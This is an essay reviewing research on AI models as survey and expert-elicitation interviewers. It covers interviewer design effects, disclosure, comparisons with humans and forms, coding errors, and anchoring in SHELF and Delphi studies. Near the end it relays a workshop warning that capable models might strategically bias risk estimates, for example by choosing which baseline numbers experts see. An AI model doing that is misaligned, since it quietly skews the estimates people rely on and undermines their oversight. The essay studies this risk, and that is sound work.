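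$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2 = \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2$ and $\rho$ is the share of the variance due to interviewers. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally precise.

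Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, report values of $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Even a $\rho$ of 0.02 almost doubles the variance when each interviewer conducts 50 interviews. Beullens and Loosveldt averaged $\rho$ over 48 questions in the European Social Survey, which uses face-to-face interviews, and found averages from 0.01 in countries such as Iceland to 0.28 in Lithuania in 2012.

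Geography may explain part of this. Interviewers usually work in one area, so opinions that neighbours share can look like an effect of the interviewer. Beullens and Loosveldt adjusted for region and population density, which removed 46% of the interviewer variance in Finland in 2012 but only 5% in Lithuania. Finland's $\rho$ was just 0.02 before the adjustment, so geography doesn't explain the high values. Of 221 journal articles from 2013 that used the survey's data, none discussed interviewer effects.

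### One interviewer for a thousand people

The table shows 1,000 interviews with $\rho = 0.02$ divided among fewer and fewer interviewers. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a question to which half the respondents answer yes.

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
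| 50 | 20 | 1.38 | 725 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.98 | 336 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 48 | 14.2 |

More interviews barely help in the bottom row. With one interviewer, the effective sample size is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 50 in this case. Running many copies of the model in parallel doesn't help either, because they all have the same tendencies and so count as one interviewer. Any random variation in the model's follow-up questions averages out across interviews, but any consistent tendency remains.

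This calculation assumes that the model's offset, the amount by which it shifts the average answer, comes from the same distribution as the human interviewers' offsets. The 14-point margin describes how uncertain the organisers should be about the result if they know nothing else about the model.

The real spread could well be smaller. Olson and colleagues list misread questions, leading probes and non-neutral behaviour among the ways interviewers affect answers, and report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience. A model can read every question exactly as written, and it doesn't speed up with experience. If $\rho$ were 0.001, the 1,000 interviews would be equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

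The value of $\rho$ could also be larger for a model. Most estimates come from surveys with fixed questions, whereas a conversational model improvises, and its training as an assistant may have given it habits that no human interviewer has. If $\rho$ were 0.28, as in Lithuania, the 1,000 interviews would have an effective sample size of less than four. Interviews by a single model can't show how large $\rho$ is, because estimating it takes at least two interviewers.

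### Errors that every respondent shares

Once the organisers choose a model, its offset is the same in every interview and so acts as bias. Standard software would report the 3.1-point margin from the top row of the table, because the data don't look clustered.

Suppose the model shifts the result by three points. With 1,000 interviews, a 95% confidence interval would contain the correct figure only a little over half the time. With 10,000 interviews, the margin of error shrinks to about one point but the shift stays at three, so the interval would almost never contain the correct figure.

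Harling and colleagues detected a problem in the Zambian survey only because male and female interviewers had obtained such different answers. If one interviewer had questioned everyone and got answers like the men's, nothing in the data would have suggested that the share naming a client might be more than twice as high.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports a small error of this type in a chatbot survey. The chatbot sorted open-ended answers into categories during the conversation, and it put some in categories where they didn't belong because respondents tended to go along with its suggestions. Every respondent talked to the same chatbot, so these errors all went in the same direction, and interviewing more people would have produced more of them.

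Asking respondents whether the interviewer was fair is a weak safeguard against bias. People in the migration study *AI Conversational Interviewing* rated the model as impartial, polite and clear, but each saw only one interview. They might have noticed an openly loaded question, but they couldn't have known whether the model was asking supporters of immigration for more reasons than it asked opponents.

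### The advantages of a consistent interviewer

A constant offset does less harm when organisers care about comparisons. If the model raises everyone's answers by three points, the difference between north and south is still correct, and so is the change between surveys taken before and after an event.

Differences between interviewers can make the answers to two questions look more closely related than they are. A single interviewer can't create a false relationship in this way. Beullens and Loosveldt illustrate the problem with two imaginary interviewers who ask about calorie intake and body mass. One gets higher answers to both questions than the other, so combining their interviews exaggerates the relationship between calories and body mass. In the real European data, removing the differences between interviewers weakened the average relationship between answers in every country, and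 by more than a third in Kosovo.

But the offset cancels only if it is the same for everyone, and the research on race suggests that it often isn't. In Gallup's surveys, Black Americans were on average 15 percentage points more likely than white Americans to say that race relations would always be a problem. If one voice interviewed everyone and respondents took it to be white, Black respondents would probably sound more hopeful than they would with a Black interviewer, while white respondents would not, so the gap would appear too small. If respondents took the voice to be Black, the gap would appear too large.

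A speaking model must have some voice. Kim and colleagues cite research in which more than 80% of listeners could identify accents associated with particular races from the word "hello". Gallup's respondents guessed the interviewer's race correctly 68% of the time, though Pew Research Center (2017) found that many people in its telephone survey guessed wrong. The politeness mechanism depends on what the respondent believes about the interviewer's race, so a wrong guess can still change the answer.

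People can still react this way when they know the interviewer is artificial. In a web survey with animated interviewers, more people reported strong opposition to preferences in hiring when the interviewer was white than when it was Black. The interviewer's gender made no difference.

The closest evidence on language models concerns persuasion. *The Sound of Persuasion* had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, and each was randomly assigned a male or female voice. Overall, the two voices were equally persuasive, but female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women. An interviewer isn't supposed to argue for anything, so the effect on a survey might be smaller. But the result suggests that organisers could test a voice on one topic, find no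 effect, and still have a problem on another.

Consistency also makes it easier to test question wording. Organisers can keep the model and its instructions fixed, change one word of a question, and run the interviews again with new respondents. They can't do that with a human team, whose members remember the first version and have their own ways of asking it. They can also assign respondents at random to different models or voices, which restores some of the comparison that a human team provides. An update by the company that supplies the model would remove this consistency halfway through a long-running survey. Every respondent would then get a new interviewer on the same day, and organisers could easily mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

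### Telling a machine what people hide from a person

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. All human interviewers provoke it to some extent, so much of it belongs to the shared term $b$, which adding more human interviewers can't remove. A machine interviewer might reduce it. Experts may be embarrassed to say they don't know, and some might admit to a wider range of uncertainty if no colleague were listening. That is a guess, and the evidence comes from other subjects.

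The better experiments used recorded questions instead of language models. Peterman, Dione and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal*, randomly assigned 3,400 women and girls to either a face-to-face interview or an audio questionnaire completed privately on a computer. The share who reported ever experiencing violence was higher in the private group, by 4 to 7 percentage points for violence by partners and 6 to 12 points for violence by others. Results elsewhere are less consistent. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) counts six earlier experiments in Africa and India, in which anonymous methods significantly increased reporting on about half of the measures of violence.

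Higher figures do not always mean that respondents were more honest. *Private but Misunderstood?* (Park, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison in rural Liberia and Malawi, in which about a third of the women interviewing themselves got basic screening questions wrong. Some reports of violence in such surveys may therefore be mistakes. Language models could help by explaining questions that a recording can only repeat.

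The evidence on language models themselves is thinner. Tirumala and colleagues recommended AI interviewers for sensitive subjects such as money and sexuality, but recent studies mostly measure how people feel about them. Most of the 104 US survey panel members in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with the AI as with a person, but that majority includes people who were equally comfortable with both. On general comfort with the interviewer, nobody in the first wave preferred the AI, and six people did in the second. *AI Moderated Research on Research*, from the trade site Insight Platforms, describes a comparison in which people rated themselves equally willing to share sensitive information with AI and human interviewers.

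Two other studies give more direct evidence of what people disclose. *MimiTalk* (2025), which introduced the interviewing system that SparkMe later outperformed, reports that participants were franker with the AI about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. Frankness is hard to judge, though, without an independent record of who had cheated. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 interviewees were more comfortable with the bot or more willing to share because they felt unobserved, but some gave it shallower answers. A more convincing experiment would randomly assign people to a human or a model interviewer and ask about something that official records can confirm, such as whether they voted.

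People also confide in interviewers who resemble them. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* cites evidence from African countries that respondents are more likely to voice hostility towards other ethnic groups when the interviewer belongs to their own. A machine belongs to no group, so respondents might feel less embarrassed with it but still withhold what they would say only to members of their own group.

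Respondents can also disclose more than is good for them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot, and many volunteered personal details that the research didn't need. Participants who could edit their transcripts afterwards with help from an AI tool left in fewer identifying details, without lowering the quality of the data.

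## AI interviews compared with human interviews and fixed forms

Researchers can judge an interview by the length, relevance, accuracy and specificity of its answers, where specific answers contain concrete details instead of generalities. They can also measure how much of the topic guide it covers, how many people finish it and how pleasant they find it. Studies have compared AI interviewers with people and with written forms on most of these measures, but hardly ever on accuracy, which matters most to anyone who wants to estimate a survival rate or a probability.

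AI interviewers tend to look best on the length of the answers they get, which is also the easiest thing to measure, since software can count words. But length is a very poor guide to how useful an answer is. A doctor's short estimate that five-year survival is between 30% and 80% is more useful than three paragraphs on the history of the drug.

Long answers don't show that the interviewer did a good job either. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, a bot running on a 2025 version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 people about their use of AI, and then a researcher interviewed them about the experience. The median answer was between 18 and 19 words in both conversations, though the topics differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The bot still interviewed badly. It was told to ask one question at a time, but it asked two or more in 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question, and people often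 answered only the first. It made a simple request for an example or more detail in only 21 turns.

### Human interviewers

Guven and colleagues ran the clearest randomised comparison with human interviewers, using the three-agent system described earlier. University students chatted by text with either the AI or a person about times when they had needed help with their studies. The AI and the human interviewers used the same guide and chat window, and the students knew which they were talking to. The two human interviewers had some training in qualitative methods but were not experts. The AI ran on OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that was small and old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. The final comparison included 20 AI interviews and 21 human ones.

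The median interview lasted between 28 and 29 minutes in both groups. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text (3,244 characters of answers, compared with 1,968). Individual answers were shorter with the AI (112 characters, compared with 150), but this difference could be due to chance.

Most of the extra text in the AI interviews seems to come from the AI's speed. Human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, while the AI took about 3. Over a whole interview, students waited roughly nine minutes with a human interviewer and a minute and a half with the AI. With these waits subtracted from the average interview length, both groups wrote about 112 characters a minute. This rough calculation from averages suggests that students wrote more with the AI because they had more time,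 not because they were more forthcoming. In a spoken interview, a person doesn't need 39 seconds to ask the next question, so much of the AI's advantage would probably disappear. The interview guide also limited the number of questions, and seven of the AI interviews reached the maximum of 44.

Two coders scored a sample of the answers without knowing who had asked the questions. Relevance averaged 4.9 out of 5 in both groups, which shows only that nearly everyone stayed on the subject. Specificity averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the human interviewers. That gap could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points, a large difference on a five-point scale.

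Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 students with a human interviewer did. They may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, or tired of its follow-up questions. Skipping loses data, but it can be better than the careless answer someone may give when they feel unable to refuse a human interviewer.

The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and, in one interview, producing long off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, but kept the four human interviews. Their conclusions are the same when they exclude all of the first day's interviews. However, the AI results come only from the revised system, and organisers who deploy one without a trial run may see similar failures.

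*AInterviewer* describes the same experiment, a pilot with 40 participants, so it does not independently support these results. The model, the topic and the free lunch for participants all match, and the paper refers readers to Guven and colleagues for the details.

Wuttke and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, in a student seminar on survey methods. (Their paper, *AI Conversational Interviewing*, shares its main title with the 2026 migration study.) Students conducted only six interviews, right after a ten-minute presentation on interviewing, and the AI conducted five. That is too few to show that an AI interviews as well as a person, let alone a professional.

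In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, two assistants checked every interviewer turn against the instructions and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview. The student interviewers rarely restated an answer to check that they had understood it, and they accounted for 94% of the violations of that rule. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer. It had asked suitable follow-up questions in earlier tests, and the researchers suspect that a small change to its instructions had side effects.

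Answers to the AI averaged 52 words, compared with 33 for answers to the human interviewers. Within the AI interviews, typed answers averaged 21 tokens and spoken ones 63, so whether people type or talk may affect the length of their answers more than whether the interviewer is an AI or a human. However, the comparison of typed and spoken answers is unreliable because only one student relied mainly on voice.

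*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) compared typing and talking more directly, and with better interviewers. Four doctoral students or recent graduates from the London School of Economics and Oxford conducted interviews face to face and by text chat, and GPT-4o conducted others by text and by voice. Eight doctoral students in sociology then graded the transcripts, knowing that there were four kinds of interview but not which kind they were reading. They graded each transcript twice, once against what a human expert could have achieved by text chat and once against what one could have achieved in person. A grade of 3 meant the interview was as good as an average expert's, and a 5 meant it was as good as the best expert's.

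| Interview | Average grade against an expert using text chat | Average grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3. The AI's lead over human interviewers in text chat could therefore be due to chance, as could the small differences between the AI's voice interviews and the face-to-face ones. The clearest pattern is that text chat makes interviews worse, especially when the interviewer is human. Human interviewers scored 1.3 points lower when typing than when face to face. An experiment that makes human interviewers type, like the one by Guven and colleagues, therefore compares the AI with humans in the format where they do worst.

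Geiecke and Jaravel also had sociologists grade 20 AI interviews against an imagined average expert, without human interviews for comparison. The average grade was 2.95, almost exactly the level of the imagined expert. This is weaker evidence because each grader had to decide what an average expert would have done. Two graders' scores for the same transcript were only moderately correlated (0.41).

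### Fixed forms

For most surveys, the realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is a form. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to either an interview with GPT-4o about what makes their lives meaningful or three open text boxes on the same subject. The interview group wrote an average of 460 words, compared with 190 for the text box group. They also rated their answers as a slightly better summary of their views, at 3.58 out of 4 compared with 3.45.

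Two sociology students then compared 20 interviews with 20 sets of written answers. They judged the interview more informative in 75% of their comparisons and the written answers more informative in one. However, Geiecke and Jaravel had paired the texts by length rank, matching the longest interviews with the longest written answers and the shortest with the shortest. The interviews were therefore usually much longer than the answers they were paired with, and the students may have preferred them for their length. The one set of written answers judged more informative was the longest in the sample.

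A text box is a weak baseline for an AI interviewer because it includes no follow-up questions. The largest experiment on follow-up questions is *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, in which Barari and colleagues at NORC surveyed 1,800 Americans online in July 2024. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, people's preferred news source and their occupation. One group answered an ordinary questionnaire. In the second group, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it (a confirmation probe), and people tended to accept the category it suggested. In the third, the chatbot asked people to say more, or to rephrase an answer that made no sense. It could ask at most one follow-up per question. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already dated in 2024.

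The ordinary questionnaire also included open-ended questions about the most important problem and the economy, so Barari and colleagues could compare the quality of the answers. Asking people to say more raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points and the share that included reasons by about 35. Relevance and completeness did not change.

These effects are large, but they partly result from the design. The coders read the original answer and the follow-up together, so anyone the chatbot had questioned got two chances to be specific. The words people added were also no more distinctive than those in ordinary answers, which suggests that the follow-ups mostly brought out points other respondents were already making. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of the answers to each question, so a fixed line asking everyone to say more might have worked almost as well, but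 the experiment didn't include one.

Geiecke and Jaravel describe a study by Cuevas and colleagues that compared a language-model interviewer with a version that asked the same follow-up questions whatever people said. People were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer but did not give it richer answers.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* compared tailored follow-up questions with fixed ones by asking 26 adults both kinds. A DeepSeek model wrote the tailored questions in response to each person's earlier answers, and the researchers wrote four fixed questions for everyone. GPT-5 then used each version of the interview to predict how the person had answered 25 moral dilemmas. It got 40.2% right with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

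Neither version of the interview helped GPT-5 much in predicting people's choices. Across all 46 people in the study, it predicted 40.0% of answers correctly after reading the full interview and 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person. The interviews contained enough information to help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but not what it needed to predict these choices. Tailored questions may still help in a conversation with an expert, who may mention something the organisers had never heard of. But there is little evidence that a model's follow-ups beat a few well-written standard ones, and a form with standard follow-ups costs almost nothing.

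### Errors in coding and summarising answers

An interviewer also has to record what people mean. Survey researchers call this live coding when it happens during the conversation, as it did when the NORC chatbot assigned answers to categories. Barari and colleagues checked whether respondents confirmed the categories, and had three human coders classify a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often each group agreed with a category the chatbot assigned.

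| Subject of the answer | Respondents agreed | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well or badly | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Although respondents know what they meant, some may have accepted categories that did not fit their answers. The coders judged that between 10% and 40% of answers fitted no category, but fewer than 5% of respondents chose "none of the above". Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer proposes. A yes to one of the probes they reproduce would also be hard to interpret. After a complaint about the price of groceries, the probe read "I interpreted your occupation as being about cost of living", followed by a question about whether that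 was correct.

The chatbot also picked up only 56% of the news sources that the human coders identified, perhaps because people abbreviate the names. When respondents did reject a category, they often chose a closely related one, and the overall popularity of the categories was similar to that in the other groups. These errors may therefore have little effect on a national estimate of what worries people most.

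They would matter more in an expert interview, where a single misunderstanding can spoil the estimate. If a model responds to a cardiologist's remarks with "so your lower limit is 30%?" and the cardiologist agrees, the organisers have learned less than they think. Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories. For a number, the interviewer could ask the expert to restate it in their own words.

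The system in *AI Telephone Surveying* miscoded some answers in its first trial, in March 2025. When people answered "liberal" to a question whose choices included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", it recorded them as somewhat liberal without asking which they meant. This shifted their recorded answers towards the political centre. The developers changed the system to ask, and it did so in the second trial in April.

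Summaries of whole interviews are harder to check. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of ChatGPT interview 66 people in Brazil about either reorganising existing code or using AI to manage software projects. Most were professionals and 19 had at least ten years of experience, which makes them the closest to experts of the participants in these studies. They spoke to ChatGPT for 10 to 15 minutes on their own devices, then submitted the summary it wrote. Gheyi and colleagues recommended the newest model at the time but didn't record which one each person used.

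Sixty-one of the 66 submissions had the expected structure, and one contained only the assistant's offer to organise some content. A well-structured summary can still be inaccurate, and Gheyi and colleagues had no full transcripts to check the summaries against. If an engineer had said that a tool was safe on projects with good tests, and the summary recorded only that it was safe, the research team would not have known. One participant noticed that the interviewer had mistaken a cough for an answer. Participants could read their summaries before submitting them, but the NORC results suggest that many people would accept a slightly inaccurate one.

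### Completion and the respondent's experience

Follow-up questions lengthen interviews and can make people quit. In the NORC experiment, the average interview lasted six minutes when the chatbot asked people to elaborate, compared with three minutes for the ordinary questionnaire. The first request to elaborate made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out, and later ones had no detectable effect. Confirmation probes did not noticeably increase dropout. People who had to elaborate rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true effect on ratings is probably a little larger, because those who disliked the survey most may have left before the rating questions.

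Completion by telephone was much lower. In the second trial of *AI Telephone Surveying*, 70 of the 104 people on the list picked up, 41 stayed past the introduction and 30 finished. Some were given 46 questions and others all 123, and 57% of those who started the long version finished it. Across both versions, roughly a quarter of those who started quit, close to the 24% that the paper cites from a study from 2000 of older recorded-voice systems. In that study, only 2% quit when the interviewer was human. However, the surveys were too different for a proper comparison, and the AI trials had no human interviewers.

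Most people who finish an AI interview say they liked it. Among the software engineers, 91% rated the experience positively and 95% found the questions clear. When Gheyi and colleagues asked about weaknesses, 29% complained of generic questions, 29% said the interviewer was not very sensitive to their answers, and 27% wanted more depth. More engineers leaned towards preferring a human interviewer (38%) than an AI (20%). These figures cover only people who submitted an interview, because the researchers didn't track those who gave up.

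Geiecke and Jaravel found the opposite among the general public. After talking to GPT-4o about meaning in life, 43% said they would choose an AI for a similar interview in future, 19% would choose a human, and the rest didn't mind. Some liked not feeling judged. People might value that when discussing their own lives, while an experienced engineer might mainly notice that the questions are generic. If so, experts may be harder to please than the respondents in most of these studies.

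### Accuracy against a known answer

None of these comparisons between interviewers checked people's accounts against a record of what happened, so the students' descriptions of how they got help with their studies may not be accurate. This is a serious gap, because someone pressed for an example may invent one, and a coder who can't tell will score the answer as more specific even though it is less accurate.

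Researchers can partly validate interviews by checking whether they predict later behaviour. Geiecke and Jaravel cite work by Chopra and Haaland in which people's interviews with an AI about the stock market predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. This result is more encouraging than the failure to predict answers to moral dilemmas, perhaps because the interviews and the later choices concerned the same subject. But it doesn't show that people's views were factually correct, since they could have held the same mistaken view for eight months.

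Research on human interviewers has come closer to measuring accuracy than research on AI interviewers. Barari and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Schober and Conrad, which found that people misunderstood survey questions less often when they and the interviewer could both ask for clarification. Researchers could test language model interviewers in a similar way, with questions about things that leave records, such as purchases or hours worked.

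Seed questions would make it possible to compare these methods with experts. Organisers could randomly assign specialists to a language model, an experienced facilitator or a form with fixed follow-ups, then compare the calibration of their estimates and the width of their ranges. The form is as important a comparison as the facilitator, because there would be little reason to use a model if the form did equally well. So far the evidence comes from students, survey panels and software engineers, and nobody in these studies scored respondents' probabilities.

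## Eliciting probabilities from experts

SHELF orders its questions to limit anchoring. A language model could follow that order exactly and still anchor the expert by offering an example meant to help.

Suppose a hospital has room to give 60 patients a year the leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel, and wants to know how many will need it. A language model interviews one specialist, following the steps in O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

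### One interview, step by step

The specialist first learns what a median and a quartile are, and practises on a different quantity. A model explaining quartiles will probably give a sample answer. If the sample is that a hospital might expect 40, 50 or 65 patients, the specialist has three anchors before the first real question. An example about the length of a river would be safer, though perhaps not completely safe, because Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it.

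The specialist then reviews a dossier of evidence. People rely too much on whatever comes to mind easily, which for experts tends to be recent work and their own work. Reviewing all the evidence just before answering helps correct this. A model that summarises the dossier can undo the benefit by opening with a quoted estimate, such as another hospital's 50 patients a year. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) showed people an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. On its scale, 0 is an estimate equal to the anchor and 1 is an estimate as far from the anchor as the true value. People averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. The other hospital's figure may well be relevant, but the specialist should read it after the rest of the evidence.

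Next, the specialist privately writes down a plausible range, wide enough that a true value outside it would be very surprising. Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence. People who give a best estimate first may adjust too little from it, which makes their ranges too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value.

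SHELF attaches no probability to these bounds, because people seem to have trouble telling 95% certainty from near certainty. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow, a 33-minute trip according to Google Maps. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were almost sure of beating. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, but if the result holds up, it is a problem for Cooke's classical method, in which experts usually give the 5% and 95% quantiles directly.

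A model can easily damage this step by suggesting a range, such as 20 to 100, as an example answer. Even a reasonable probe like "Could it be as high as 80?" introduces a number. In SHELF's challenge, the interviewer asks the specialist to imagine that the true value is just outside their range, which uses only the specialist's own bound.

The specialist then gives a median. The bounds already recorded are also anchors, but one is low and the other is high, so their effects should roughly cancel. The quartiles divide each half again, leaving four ranges equally likely to contain the true value. The specialist never has to judge a small probability such as 5%, which people find difficult.

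The model could introduce an anchor by paraphrasing an expert's answer. If the expert says "about thirty, maybe a bit more" and the model replies "So, around 35", an expert who agrees has changed their median estimate. Their agreement wouldn't prove that 35 was right, as the NORC chatbot survey showed. The model can avoid this by asking for an exact figure and repeating it unchanged.

Some organisers prefer the roulette method, in which the expert spreads counters over a row of ranges to show how likely each one is. Whoever chooses the ranges influences the answer, because people tend to spread probability too evenly across them. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was a single category and 10.4% when he split it in two. The sample was again small, but if the effect is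 real, a model that offered the hospital's specialist three narrow ranges below 30 and one above it would push the estimate down.

Software then fits a smooth curve to the answers. The package *bayprior* (2026) offers six families of curve and can work from quantiles, counters, or an average and a spread. The fit is rarely exact, because a typical curve has two adjustable parameters and the expert has given three numbers. The expert therefore needs to see what the curve implies and revise any answer that leads to something they don't believe. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, describes experts revising their distributions on a live graph or with a statistician who draws the curve for them. At O'Hagan's 2014 workshop on long-term illness, the group rejected a symmetrical curve and chose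 a lopsided one. He pointed out that this curve ruled out any fall of more than 2%, and the group accepted that.

Feedback like this is useful because it shows experts what their own answers imply. A model can safely tell the specialist that their quartiles imply a 12% chance of more than 60 patients, as long as software calculated the figure. But if the model adds that other hospitals would put the chance nearer 20%, it supplies another anchor, and the specialist may revise the quartiles to match.

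### How a small shift changes the result

Suppose the specialist's quartiles are 20, 30 and 45. Each is one and a half times the one before, which fits a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The upper quartile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(45/30)}{0.674} \approx 0.60$$

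and the chance of more patients than the hospital can treat is

$$P(X > 60) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(60/30)}{0.60}\right) \approx 0.12$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from the middle.

Now suppose the model mentions the other hospital's 50 patients before asking for the median. Researchers measure the pull of someone else's number by the weight of advice,

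$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the number they then see and $F$ is their final estimate. A weight of 0 means they ignored the number, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research that found an average weight of about 0.3. With that weight, the specialist's median would become $30 + 0.3 \times (50 - 30) = 36$. If the relative spread stays the same, the quartiles become 24 and 54, and the chance of more than 60 patients becomes 20%.

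The median has risen by only a fifth, but the chance of running out of places has gone from about one in eight to one in five. The true shift could be smaller or larger, because an average weight from studies of advice may not apply to a number the model mentions only in passing, but either way nothing in the transcript would look like a mistake.

Shifts like this can compound when organisers combine several estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes models built from estimates of how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much harm they do. If a risk model multiplies four such estimates and the interviewer has raised each by a fifth, the final risk estimate roughly doubles, since $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but these all push the result upward.

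### Numbers that experts need

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, experts struggle to make informed judgements without data to calibrate on. An interviewer therefore can't withhold every number and has to decide which figures to show them and when.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) shows how hard it is to judge afterwards how a figure given to experts affected their estimates. Experts estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in creating malware with the help of language models of varying ability. The organisers had told them that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five minutes to compare and discuss their estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise them.

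For the least capable language model, the panels' average estimates were only slightly above 25%. This could be because a weak model gives attackers little help, or because the experts anchored on the 25% figure. Every expert saw that figure, so the study provides no way to separate the two explanations.

The workshop report also warns that estimates of the dangers of language models become circular if language models supply them, and that more capable models might bias the figures strategically. The report is discussing simulated experts, but an AI interviewer could cause the same problem by choosing which baseline to show a human expert. This would be harder to notice because the final number would still come from a person.

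### The summary between Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, whoever writes the anonymous summary between rounds, often called the mediator, can also anchor the experts' estimates, even if every first-round interview was faultless.

Suppose five specialists give the hospital medians of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 patients. These have a median of 30 and a mean of 41, so an accurate summary could tell someone who answered 30 either that they were in the middle of the panel or that they were well below the average. The mediator also decides which reasons to include and how much space to give each. If the mediator explains the 90 at length and barely mentions the case for 20, everyone on the panel reads the same slanted account, and averaging their revised answers won't remove the slant.

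Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, describe a cautious way to use a model in such a study. The work took place at Google and used its Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about treating insomnia, and Gemini took the same side as the majority on 19 of them. The exception concerned a class of sleeping drugs called dual orexin receptor antagonists. Gemini endorsed them without reservation, while the specialists gave mixed ratings and were cautious about the long-term data. (An earlier comparison with published expert panels is harder to interpret, because the paper puts the agreement at 95% of 40 statements in one place and 84% of 32 in another.)

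Speed and Metwally then ran two studies of exercise training with six senior experts each. A human facilitator still did most of the interviewer's work. The facilitator chose and checked the sources Gemini could use, developed the questionnaires with its help, and vetted its material before the panel saw it. The facilitator also asked experts to clarify their answers, classified their reasons, and decided whether the experts agreed.

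All 159 topics in the study of strength and mixed training ended in some form of agreement, but for 94 of them the agreement was "conditional", meaning that the experts' ratings varied and the facilitator judged that their reasons could be reconciled. A model acting as facilitator would need to distinguish experts who disagree from experts who are thinking of different patients, and the study didn't test whether Gemini could.

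The study also provides little evidence on anchoring. The experts rated their agreement on a five-point scale in a single round, and gave no probabilities. Speed and Metwally credit Gemini with helping to resolve disagreements, but no comparison panel worked without it, so they couldn't measure whether its material changed anyone's rating. In the endurance study, Gemini chose "neutral" or "unsure" less often than the experts did. If experts read similarly confident material before answering, they might become more confident too.

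### A Delphi study without people

*Scalable Delphi* replaces both the mediator and the experts with language models. It gives a model five roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and each simulated expert writes an estimate and the reasons for it. The mediator then summarises the estimates statistically, lists the main arguments for higher and lower values, and notes where the panel agrees and disagrees, without attributing views to anyone. The simulated experts read this summary and revise their estimates.

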